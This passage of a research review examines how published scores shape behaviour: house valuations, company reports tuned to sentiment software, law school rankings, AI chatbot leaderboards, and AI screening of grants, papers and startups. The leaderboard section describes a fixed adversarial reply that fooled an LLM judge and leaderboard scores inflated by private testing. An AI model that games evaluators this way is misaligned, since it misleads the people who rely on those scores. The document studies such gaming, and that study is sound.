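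The two studies don't contradict each other. An error never shrinks if the weight on the published valuation is 1, but the measured weight is far lower. Malik and Manzoor also used Zillow's updates to estimate it at about 15%, so a valuation $10,000 higher raised the expected sale price by $1,500. They found that reliance varied with the width of the published range, and their mechanism depends on this variation. Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, studied 120,482 sales and found that people rely more on the valuation when their other information is harder to interpret. Finding out whether reliance is increasing would require repeating the measurement every few years.

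A major update in June 2021 gives one hint that Zillow's algorithm had been overconfident. In the three months before the update, its valuations were wrong by 4.36% on average, and its published ranges were 22.69% wide. In the three months after, the average error fell to 3.41%, but the ranges widened to 24.66%. An algorithm that becomes more accurate and less confident at the same time was probably too confident before. Malik and Manzoor say that this makes overconfidence plausible but doesn't confirm their model. The change also points to a safeguard that the model leaves out, since Zillow can widen its ranges whenever it notices a problem. In the model, even buyers and sellers who understood the feedback loop would reduce the effect but not remove it.

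### Whether buyers and sellers gain

Errors in published valuations can do damage before they fade, and that damage has to be weighed against the benefit of publishing. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the net effect for 4,027 homes listed in Pittsburgh between February and October 2019, and finds that buyers and sellers both gain on average. A seller who is unsure what a house is worth may accept an early low offer. With a valuation to go by, the seller can wait for a buyer who really wants that house.

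Summaries of the study disagree slightly about the size of the gain. Miller's *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market*, from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that valuations raised buyers' surplus (what a house is worth to its buyer minus what the buyer pays) by 5.4% and sellers' profits by 4.2%. *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, and NYU Stern's *Zillow’s Zestimate* both give 5.94% and 4.36%. All three report larger gains in poor neighbourhoods, where Zillow's valuations are less accurate, than in rich ones. People in poor neighbourhoods started out knowing less about what houses were worth, so they learned more from even a rough valuation.

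Some sellers lose out despite the favorable averages. NYU Stern notes that houses valued too high can take longer to sell, and those valued too low may sell for less. INFORMS reports that 44% of homes valued too low still brought their sellers higher profits, so most did not. One of the researchers nevertheless calls the result "a win-win environment for both seller and buyer".

These gains come from a model of how people buy and sell, fitted to the Pittsburgh data and then run with the valuations removed, not from a comparison of places with and without Zillow. In the model, each buyer looks at one house at a time, and no two buyers bid against each other. The model also treats the valuation as an unbiased signal of a house's value, so it can't include the harm that Malik and Manzoor describe, in which valuations and prices drift away from that value together. The estimate is therefore better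 evidence about the first effect of publishing a fairly good valuation than about the effect of decades of retraining on the results.

### Company reports written for software

Companies write the texts that investors' software scores, whereas a homeowner can't easily change the data Zillow's algorithm uses. American public companies must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Programs downloaded these reports 360,861 times in 2003 and about 165 million times in 2016, or 78% of all downloads that year. Many investors use such programs to measure a report's tone and trade on the result. Each investor's scores are private, but the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published one method of calculating them in 2011.

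One method of scoring company reports counts negative words from a list made for finance. Researchers had previously mostly used a psychological dictionary from Harvard. Nearly three quarters of the words it lists as negative, such as "liability", aren't normally bad news in a company report. Companies could also read the new list and see which words would lower their scores.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, tested whether companies acted on this. They compared companies whose earlier reports had many downloads by programs with companies whose reports had few, before and after 2011. They also compared words on the new list with words in the Harvard dictionary. If companies with many machine readers simply had better news after 2011, they should have used fewer negative words from both lists.

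Until 2011, companies with more machine readers and those with fewer showed similar trends in their use of negative words. After that, those with more machine readers used fewer words from the new list, but no fewer from the Harvard dictionary. Companies with downloads one standard deviation higher had an extra drop of about one word per thousand, compared with an average of 16 negative words per thousand. Words such as "restatement", "declined", "misstatement" and "alleged" became 10% to 35% less frequent across all companies. In one version of the analysis, companies with more machine readers used slightly more Harvard words, perhaps as replacements.

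Some of these words might have become rarer because companies had fewer restatements and restructurings to report as the financial crisis receded. The result held when Cao and colleagues controlled for restatements, restructurings and dismissals of chief executives. The timing in the comparison is a little imprecise, because Loughran and McDonald's paper had been online since 2009.

How much companies responded depended on what they stood to gain or lose. Those about to raise more money from investors cut the listed words more than others did. Companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits cut them less, presumably because shareholders can sue over a report that plays down bad news.

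Companies with more machine readers also formatted their reports so that software could find the tables and extract the numbers more easily. This adaptation isn't gaming, because it helps readers without making the company look better. NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which summarises an early version of the study, mentions tags that let a program recognise a table.

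A company can easily evade a word list by replacing "declined" with a synonym. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, takes whole sentences into account. Cao and colleagues used a version of it to classify the sentences in which managers discuss their company's results. Between 2016–2017 and 2019, companies whose shareholders were better equipped to use AI reduced their share of negative sentences more than other companies did. Cao and colleagues measured how well equipped shareholders were by whether a company's investors had advertised AI jobs, and by how many people with computing degrees lived in the states where the investors were based.

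This second test is weaker than the first. It covers only one year of reports after BERT's release and has no second measure of tone for comparison, as the first test had in the Harvard dictionary. The version of BERT that scored the sentences dates from 2020, so companies can't have tuned their 2019 reports to it. They may have been writing for earlier software, or just writing more positively. But some companies run drafts through software before filing them, and they can use this method to improve their scores from a language model as well as from a word list.

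Managers may also adapt their voices. In recordings of 43,462 calls with investors from 2010 to 2016, software rated managers as sounding more positive at companies with more machine readers, even after accounting for how earnings compared with analysts' expectations. Luke Ellis, then head of the investment firm Man Group, described being coached to avoid phrases that algorithms might pick up.

The tone of reports predicted share returns less well after 2011. Gaming would have this effect, but so would competition, because any published trading signal tends to stop working once enough investors use it, and Cao and colleagues can't separate the two causes.

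### A ranking with a public formula

The longest record of people adapting to a published formula comes from American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked every year since 1990. AI did not produce these rankings. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed more than a hundred deans, other administrators and professors about how the ranking had affected their schools.

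For years, surveys of academics, lawyers and judges made up 40% of a school's score. Respondents had to rate nearly 200 schools and barely knew most of them, so many relied on reputations that earlier rankings had helped create. Applicants reinforced this effect. A school that dropped a few places because of tiny differences in its figures could lose some applicants with high test scores. That lowered its average test score, which was also part of the formula, and so lowered its next rank.

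Schools also targeted the measures in the formula directly. They moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores. Some admitted weaker applicants only as part-time students, because the magazine counted only the test scores of full-time students. Some gave their unemployed graduates temporary jobs so that they would count as employed. The part-time places and temporary jobs were mostly gaming, but the scholarships also changed who could afford to study law, and where.

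The magazine responded by changing the formula to count part-time students from 2009 and, later, to give less credit for jobs that the schools paid for. The second change made gaming harder but also penalised schools that funded worthwhile jobs. When Yale's law school stopped supplying data in November 2022, its dean complained that the ranking treated graduates on school-funded public-interest fellowships as if they were unemployed. Harvard withdrew the same day, and about forty other schools followed.

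The magazine went on ranking every school, including those that withdrew, from figures that schools have to publish anyway. But in 2023 the magazine cut the surveys from 40% to 25% of the score, put much more weight on jobs and on passing the bar exam, and gave the fellowships full credit again. After more than thirty years, the ranking had still not settled into a form that neither the schools nor the magazine would try to change.

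### Chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot developers respond to scores much faster than law schools do, because they can produce a new version in days. On AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that Stanford researchers started in 2023, each chatbot answers the same 805 requests. A version of GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model and judges which is better. The chatbot's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins.

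The judge favored long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the same model won 22.9% of comparisons when they told it to be brief and 64.3% when they told it to be thorough. A developer could therefore raise a chatbot's rank on the leaderboard by training it to be wordy, and users would get wordier chatbots whether they wanted them or not.

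To correct for length, Dubois and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the judge's choices that included the difference in length as one of the causes, then calculated how often each chatbot would have won if both answers had been equally long. This narrowed the same chatbot's range of win rates to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the leaderboard's correlation with rankings based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

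The length correction solved the problem of length, but the judge could still be fooled in other ways. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted a "chatbot" that gave the same prepared text in reply to every request. The text was designed to confuse the judge, and it won 86.5% of comparisons even with the length correction. Nobody would choose to use this program, so its score did not reflect its quality at all.

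Ranking chatbots by human votes avoids that trick, but companies still have an incentive to inflate their scores. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models. Scores depend partly on luck, so the highest of many tends to overstate how good that version is. If 27 equally good versions had scores with a typical random error of 10 points (an invented figure), the top scorer would appear about 20 points better than it was.

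Singh and colleagues also found that the large companies received far more of the votes and requests, which they could use for training. In an experiment, adding such data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test made from similar requests, but did not similarly improve its score on a test of general knowledge. The model had become better at what Arena visitors ask for, which is partly a real improvement and partly preparation for the test. The Arena's operators disputed some of the figures and said that private testing was open to every developer. They had already begun to adjust their rankings for length and formatting, because human voters like long, neatly formatted answers too.

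### Why errors in house prices fade

In the housing market, errors shrank without anyone redesigning the score. The other scores needed repeated repairs or lost some of their value. One difference between these markets is how much people can find out for themselves. A home buyer can walk through a house, pay for a survey and visit three others in the same street. Someone choosing a law school can't try out the degree, and a professor who has to rate nearly 200 schools has little information beyond their reputations. The less people know independently, the more their decisions follow the score, and the more the score affects the outcome.

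Gaming also has a large downside for a house seller. The simplest method is to ask for too much, since Zillow's valuation follows the asking price. In the simulation by Fu and colleagues, an owner who asks for 112 instead of 102 raises the valuation by 5.65, which adds less than half a point to the sale price but increases the average wait for a sale from 18 weeks to 34. Replacing a word in an annual report or telling a chatbot to write longer answers has almost no downside by comparison.

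The third difference is the sale itself. A buyer who trusts an inflated valuation loses money, so the sale price reflects a judgement that somebody was willing to back with money. In the simplified version of the simulation, if Zillow learned only from asking prices, each round would multiply an error by 0.72, and an initial error of 20 would still be 7.4 after three rounds. If it learned only from sale prices, the multiplier would be 0.11, and the error would be down to 2.3 after one round. Zillow took the same risk as other buyers when it used algorithms to buy and resell houses. It closed that business in 2021 after paying more for many of them than it could expect to get back.

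Market prices don't correct every score in this way. Company reports feed into share prices, which change every second, yet companies kept avoiding the listed words. Investors who trust an artificially cheerful report will lose money and may learn to ignore its tone, but that makes the score less useful without bringing the avoided words back. A sale price can correct a Zillow valuation because the two measure nearly the same thing, but nobody buys or sells the tone of a report. Even a sale price can't correct a valuation if the buyers have no opinion of their own, which is the situation Malik and Manzoor warn about.

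These markets differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from comparing them how much each factor contributes. But research grants seem more like the law schools than the houses. Few backers can judge a specialised project for themselves, applicants can easily rewrite a proposal, and nobody can resell a grant at a loss. Startups have prices, but investors who have seen the score help to set them. Sceptics mostly stay out instead of pushing the price down, because betting against a private company is hard.

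A funder could still get some of the correction that a sale provides by paying reviewers who have never seen the scores to rate some of the projects, and including their ratings whenever it retrains the evaluator. In Hardt's simple model, making these ratings half of the data for every kind of project would reduce a feedback strength of 1.2, at which scores diverge, to 0.6, at which they settle.

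## AI screening of grants, papers and startups in practice

Research funders, conferences and investors mostly keep their AI evaluators' output internal or show it only to the applicant. The evaluators are also too new for anyone to have followed a feedback loop through several rounds, as researchers could with Zillow. Grants offer the most evidence, partly because one funder's attempt went wrong in public.

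### A funder that let AI reject proposals

Oxford University leads CRANE, a network for cybersecurity researchers. The network started with £6 million from a British research council, according to ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*. In June 2026 it invited its members to propose pilot projects lasting up to nine months. It had about £580,000 to award in grants of up to £50,000.

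One of the research topics in CRANE's call (2026) was how to avoid automation bias and "maintain meaningful human control". In the call document, CRANE published its criteria and told applicants that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that a panel would make the final ranking decisions. CRANE did not warn them in the document that AI alone could reject an application, but by late September they knew that it had done so for half of them. Times Higher Education reported on 5 October that CRANE had committed to redoing the whole review after an outcry.

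CRANE had promised to keep proposals confidential, so the judgement was private and other funders had no scores to react to. The applicants objected to the use of AI, and the funder changed its behaviour. CRANE plans two more phases of funding, which may be the first chance to see whether its members have started to write for an AI reader.

The second review could be more informative than the first because people will read every proposal, including the half that the AI rejected. Funders seldom learn anything about proposals that a screening tool has removed. If the reviewers don't know which proposals the AI rejected, their ratings will show how many good ones it threw out. Keeping this from them may be hard, because CRANE recruits reviewers from its own members and lets them apply too, so some reviewers may have had proposals rejected by the AI. The delay also leaves less time for the projects,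 which the call asked to end by June 2027. A nine-month project had to start in October, the month in which CRANE announced that it would restart the review.

The Spanish foundation la Caixa used AI for triage before CRANE did. Its language models pick out proposals that are unlikely to succeed, and people then quickly check those proposals to catch mistakes, according to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026). This check also gives the foundation some data on the AI's errors, which a funder that rejects proposals automatically does not collect.

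### Different policies at UKRI and the European Research Council

CRANE's money comes from a council within UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for British public research funding. Two weeks before the news about CRANE broke, UKRI had announced eight changes to how it assesses grants, aiming to at least halve processing times by 2031. One is a trial in which UKRI will run AI on past applications and compare its conclusions with the decisions people made at the time.

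UKRI has a strong reason to look for help. Its applications rose by more than 80% over seven years while the number of grants it funded halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI to smooth peer review*. These figures mean that an application's chance of success fell by more than 70%. Applications to other funders have also grown, with increases ranging from 14% for a British Academy fellowship to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, according to Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*

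This is the clearest change in applicants' behaviour that funders have measured, but AI evaluators probably didn't cause it. James Wilsdon, who directs the institute, points out that the sharp increases began soon after ChatGPT's launch and attributes much of the rise to AI writing tools. Salmon (2026) adds in *The challenges of grant assessment reform* that tighter budgets have left researchers with fewer opportunities and more pressure to win those that remain.

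A retrospective trial is safe for applicants because UKRI made the decisions long ago. It can't measure performative effects, because the applicants wrote for human reviewers and had no reason to please an AI. It will show how accurate the AI is before anyone adapts to it, which UKRI could use as a baseline. If UKRI later used AI openly, and the AI's agreement with reviewers who hadn't seen its scores then fell, gaming would be a likely cause.

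In March 2026, the European Research Council (ERC) barred its reviewers from delegating evaluation to AI. Its guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), let reviewers use AI to polish their language or look up a topic. Reviewers may not use it to summarise a proposal so they can avoid reading it in full, or to draft a review that they then edit. The ban on summaries and assessments covers even models running on a reviewer's own computer, so privacy is only part of the reason for it. Reviewers also may not ask an AI whether their review has missed an important point, which is close to what the ICLR system did for thousands of reviewers in 2025.

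If reviewers obey the ERC's rule, there is no AI score to publish, imitate or game. But the ERC would struggle to detect a reviewer who secretly consults a local model, and applicants who suspect that some reviewers do so may write for AI anyway. Similarly, Goergen and colleagues found that some job candidates reported adapting to an algorithm that didn't exist.

Several of UKRI's other measures could affect the feedback loop as much as AI does. One is to interview applicants for higher-risk awards, which makes polished text matter less. Another is to limit applications in popular calls, often by capping how many each university may submit. Salmon warns that such caps shift work to universities, which may choose less well than the funder would. Caps also hide part of the selection from the funder. If a university used an AI evaluator to pick its one permitted proposal, the funder would never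 see the rejected proposals and so couldn't check their quality.

### How closely AI scores match reviewers

UKRI has already let researchers test AI on recent applications inside a secure computer system. This work led to Thelwall and colleagues' study of 2,267 applications from four calls in 2023. The scores stayed private. Scores from Google's Gemma 3 27B correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' averages. Given two proposals, the model would choose the one the reviewers preferred 57% to 61% of the time, depending on the call, compared with 50% by chance.

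Suppose a funder used this model as CRANE used its AI, and rejected the lower half of the ranking. If the scores follow bell curves, the funder would reject about three in ten of the proposals that reviewers would have placed in the top tenth. Based on how well reviewers agree with each other, one human reviewer doing the same job would reject about a quarter of them. The model is somewhat worse than a person, but the bigger problem is that any single reader, human or AI, is too unreliable to reject half of the field.

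The model was much worse at matching the scores of the panels that make the later decisions. Its correlation with individual panel members averaged 0.14, compared with 0.38 between two panel members. One explanation from Thelwall and colleagues is that panel members may use the scale more consistently than occasional reviewers do. But panel members also see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so some of their agreement may come from having read the same reviews, as with Morris and Shin's backers, who all see one public signal. The model didn't have those reviews, so the gap probably exaggerates how much better panel members are at judging a proposal independently.

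Publishing the model's scores would raise a further problem, because they hardly differ from each other. On a scale from 1 to 6, reviewers' average scores in the largest call had a standard deviation of 0.83, and the model's had one of 0.25. If the model's scores follow a bell curve, about half of the call's 752 proposals were within a third of a point of each other. Publishing these scores would therefore tell readers very little. Publishing ranks instead could put two proposals a hundred places apart when their scores differ by less than a tenth of a point.

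Thelwall and colleagues suggest that an AI could replace one reviewer at the first stage. The correlations give an estimate of how much this would help, assuming that everyone's scores reflect one underlying quality plus independent errors. The average of two reviewers' scores would correlate 0.62 with quality. Adding a third reviewer would raise this to 0.70, while adding the model instead would raise it to 0.66, a little over half the benefit. The funder would first have to rescale the model's scores to the same spread as the reviewers', or they would barely affect the average. But if applicants learned to game the model until its scores were unrelated to quality, including it would lower the correlation to 0.53, and the funder would do better with the two reviewers alone.

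The study's figures may understate what AI can do, because the model was given only two sections of each application and UKRI's confidentiality rules limited the choice to models that could run offline. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports a similar result for much older material, Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Several models scored the applications, and the correlation with expert scores averaged 0.22. The highest correlation, 0.33, came from Gemma 3 27B when it was given only the titles and summaries. With the full text, it reached 0.24. The sample of 142 applications is too small to conclude much from this difference. If the difference is real, a funder that used summaries would get scores closer to the experts' for now, but would also make gaming easier, since applicants would have only a few hundred words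 to optimise.

### A test of stronger models on AI safety proposals

The strongest models are not clearly better at judging research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project of the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Safety research is hard to judge because much of it concerns risks from future systems, so nobody can quickly check whether an idea was good.

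Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements in which the researchers had strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, give or take about 10 points. Most models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the best on general tests of AI agents at the time.

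Fable 5's 60% on the TASTE pairs is probably a worse result than the same score on British applications, because the British figure covers all pairs, including many that reviewers could hardly tell apart, whereas the TASTE pairs have a clear winner. The selection also raises the researchers' score. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions and the filtering, so their 77% doesn't show how well they would judge borderline proposals, where a funder most needs help.

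Fable 5 did better, scoring 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question. Random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answers the question in such pairs. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but a funding call on a set theme produces this kind of comparison. Applicants could also easily tailor their proposals to an evaluator that rewards matching the wording of the call.

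TASTE provides evidence only about accuracy, because a model wrote the proposals and no applicant had money or anything else at stake.

### How amplification hides a weak score

A private score that correlates weakly with quality does limited damage if other evidence can outweigh it. Once people act on the score, it can look much more accurate than it is. This effect is easy to calculate if a project's outcome equals its quality plus its score times the feedback strength, and scores and quality have the same variance.

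| Score's correlation with quality | Correlation with outcomes at a feedback strength of 0.4 | Correlation with outcomes at a feedback strength of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

With a feedback strength of 0.4, the figure used earlier for the invented funder, the correlation between an evaluator's scores and project outcomes rises from 0.26 to 0.56. A good evaluator gains much less, because its scores mostly push projects in the direction their quality would have taken them anyway. The funder might see the 0.56 in its records as a good result and give the weaker evaluator more influence. Retraining on those outcomes would then carry the old errors into the new scores, along with the stable signal the funder wants.

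Nobody has measured how strongly published AI scores affect the grants they assess. The closest evidence is about human scores, from a 2018 study of Dutch research funding by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, which Trattner and LaRosa describe. The study compared early-career applicants who scored just above and just below the cut-off. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding, partly because applicants who had just missed out were less likely to apply again. The study did not find that the winners got more funding later because the first grant had enabled better research.

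The Dutch applicants resemble the two equal proposals that scored 8 and 5, except that a human panel chose between them and the winners also received money. The study can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of being known as a winner. It does show that a difference too small to mean anything can have large consequences. A ranking by a model whose scores are bunched together would contain many such differences.

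Some defences against AI-written applications could make the amplification stronger. As polished prose becomes less informative, Trattner and LaRosa expect panels to rely more on preliminary data, established partnerships and past delivery. These are harder to fake, but they also depend on who won earlier grants. Giving them more weight may reduce gaming but also make this round's scores depend more on last round's. Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants for promising questions that lack data or partners. Funders would judge each grant by the uncertainty it would resolve. Such grants would fund projects that the evaluator would otherwise score low, and so produce some of the missing data on what those projects can achieve.

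Geraint Rees, who studies grant funding with Wilsdon, worries that if AI agents both write and review proposals, the system would end up measuring "how well agents simulate what funders have previously rewarded" (Times Higher Education, *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*). This prediction is an opinion, but it describes a possible stable state. If the same kinds of model write the proposals, score them and learn from the results, the scores could match the results while unusual ideas disappear from the competition.

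### AI reviews at conferences

Conferences have shown applicants more of an AI evaluator's output than funders have. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference held in January 2026, every main-track paper that went to full review received one review labelled as AI-generated alongside the human ones. The AI reviews included no scores or recommendations to accept or reject. The organisers reported that the system reviewed almost 23,000 papers in less than a day. Authors and reviewers who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews to human ones on some points, including technical accuracy.

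The survey measured what people thought of the AI reviews. Whether the reviews changed the papers or the decisions is harder to establish, because every paper got one and there was no comparison group. The randomised trial at ICLR in 2025 had a comparison group, and it found that the AI's private comments changed the text of many reviews but not the average scores. The AI reviews at AAAI-26 left out scores, which probably limited their influence, since authors had no number to optimise and reviewers had none to copy. Reviewers who read an AI review before finishing their own can still pick up an argument from it, and their verdicts would then no longer be an independent check on the AI.

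Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required AI systems to be the main authors of its papers and used language models for the first round of reviewing. The organisers posted the papers and reviews online, so anyone could study what the AI reviewers rewarded. It was a single event, so it couldn't show how authors would respond to those reviews at a second one. Because the main authors were AI systems, their reactions also might not have told us much about human researchers with careers at stake.

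Growth in the number of papers is easier to document. On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, explaining in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Submissions rose again to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). These figures measure only volume, and AI writing tools can explain the growth without any author having reacted to an AI evaluator. But the growth puts more pressure on conferences and journals to let AI do more of the reviewing, which would give authors a stronger reason to optimise their papers for AI reviewers.

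### Investors who screen startups with data

Venture capital firms have used software to find and screen startups for years, and there is some evidence on how it changes their decisions. In *Data-driven Investors*, Maxime Bonelli studied firms that adopted data technologies for this purpose. After adopting them, the firms put more of their money into startups whose businesses resembled those of earlier startups. They became better at picking companies that survived and raised more money, but less likely to back the rare companies that become major successes.

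The screening was private, so Bonelli's result is about the investors who used the software, not about people reacting to published scores. One would expect any method that learns from past companies to cause the shift toward familiar businesses, because a really new business has few predecessors in the data. Founders who noticed the shift would have a reason to present their companies as variations on something that had already worked, or to start such companies. That performative effect on the supply of startups would be larger than the effect on any single firm's choices.

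Raising more money is an imperfect measure of a startup's success because it depends on other investors, who may use similar data and software. The firms that adopted data technologies may therefore have improved partly by getting better at predicting what other investors will like. Survival has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since a startup that can't raise money often closes. Major successes depend more on customers, and the firms that adopted data technologies did worse on that measure.

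Crunchbase, a database of private companies, comes closer to publishing a score. In 2025 it began showing its users AI predictions of whether a company would raise money, be bought or go public. It has advertised a precision of up to 95% for its funding predictions, meaning that up to 95% of the funding rounds it predicted happened, based on its own tests against past data. A model can reach high precision by predicting only the most obvious rounds, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many rounds the model missed and how many of the companies it selected would have raised money anyway.

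Tests on past data also leave out any effect of publication, because investors couldn't see the predictions when they made those decisions. Investors can now see them, and they use Crunchbase to decide which startups to contact. A startup with a high prediction may get more calls and so raise money more easily, which would make the prediction more accurate even though Crunchbase had learned nothing new about the startup. If the effect were strong enough, the same startup could have two self-consistent forecasts, as in the earlier example, where either 40% or 5% would come true if published. A prediction that a company will go public is probably less self-fulfilling, because going public takes years and depends on revenue, which a Crunchbase page does little to change.

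Crunchbase could measure how its predictions affect fundraising by hiding them for a random sample of startups and comparing how many startups in each group raise money. A funder could do the same with its AI scores by publishing half of them and withholding the rest for a few years. No study seems to have made this comparison yet for grants, papers or startups.
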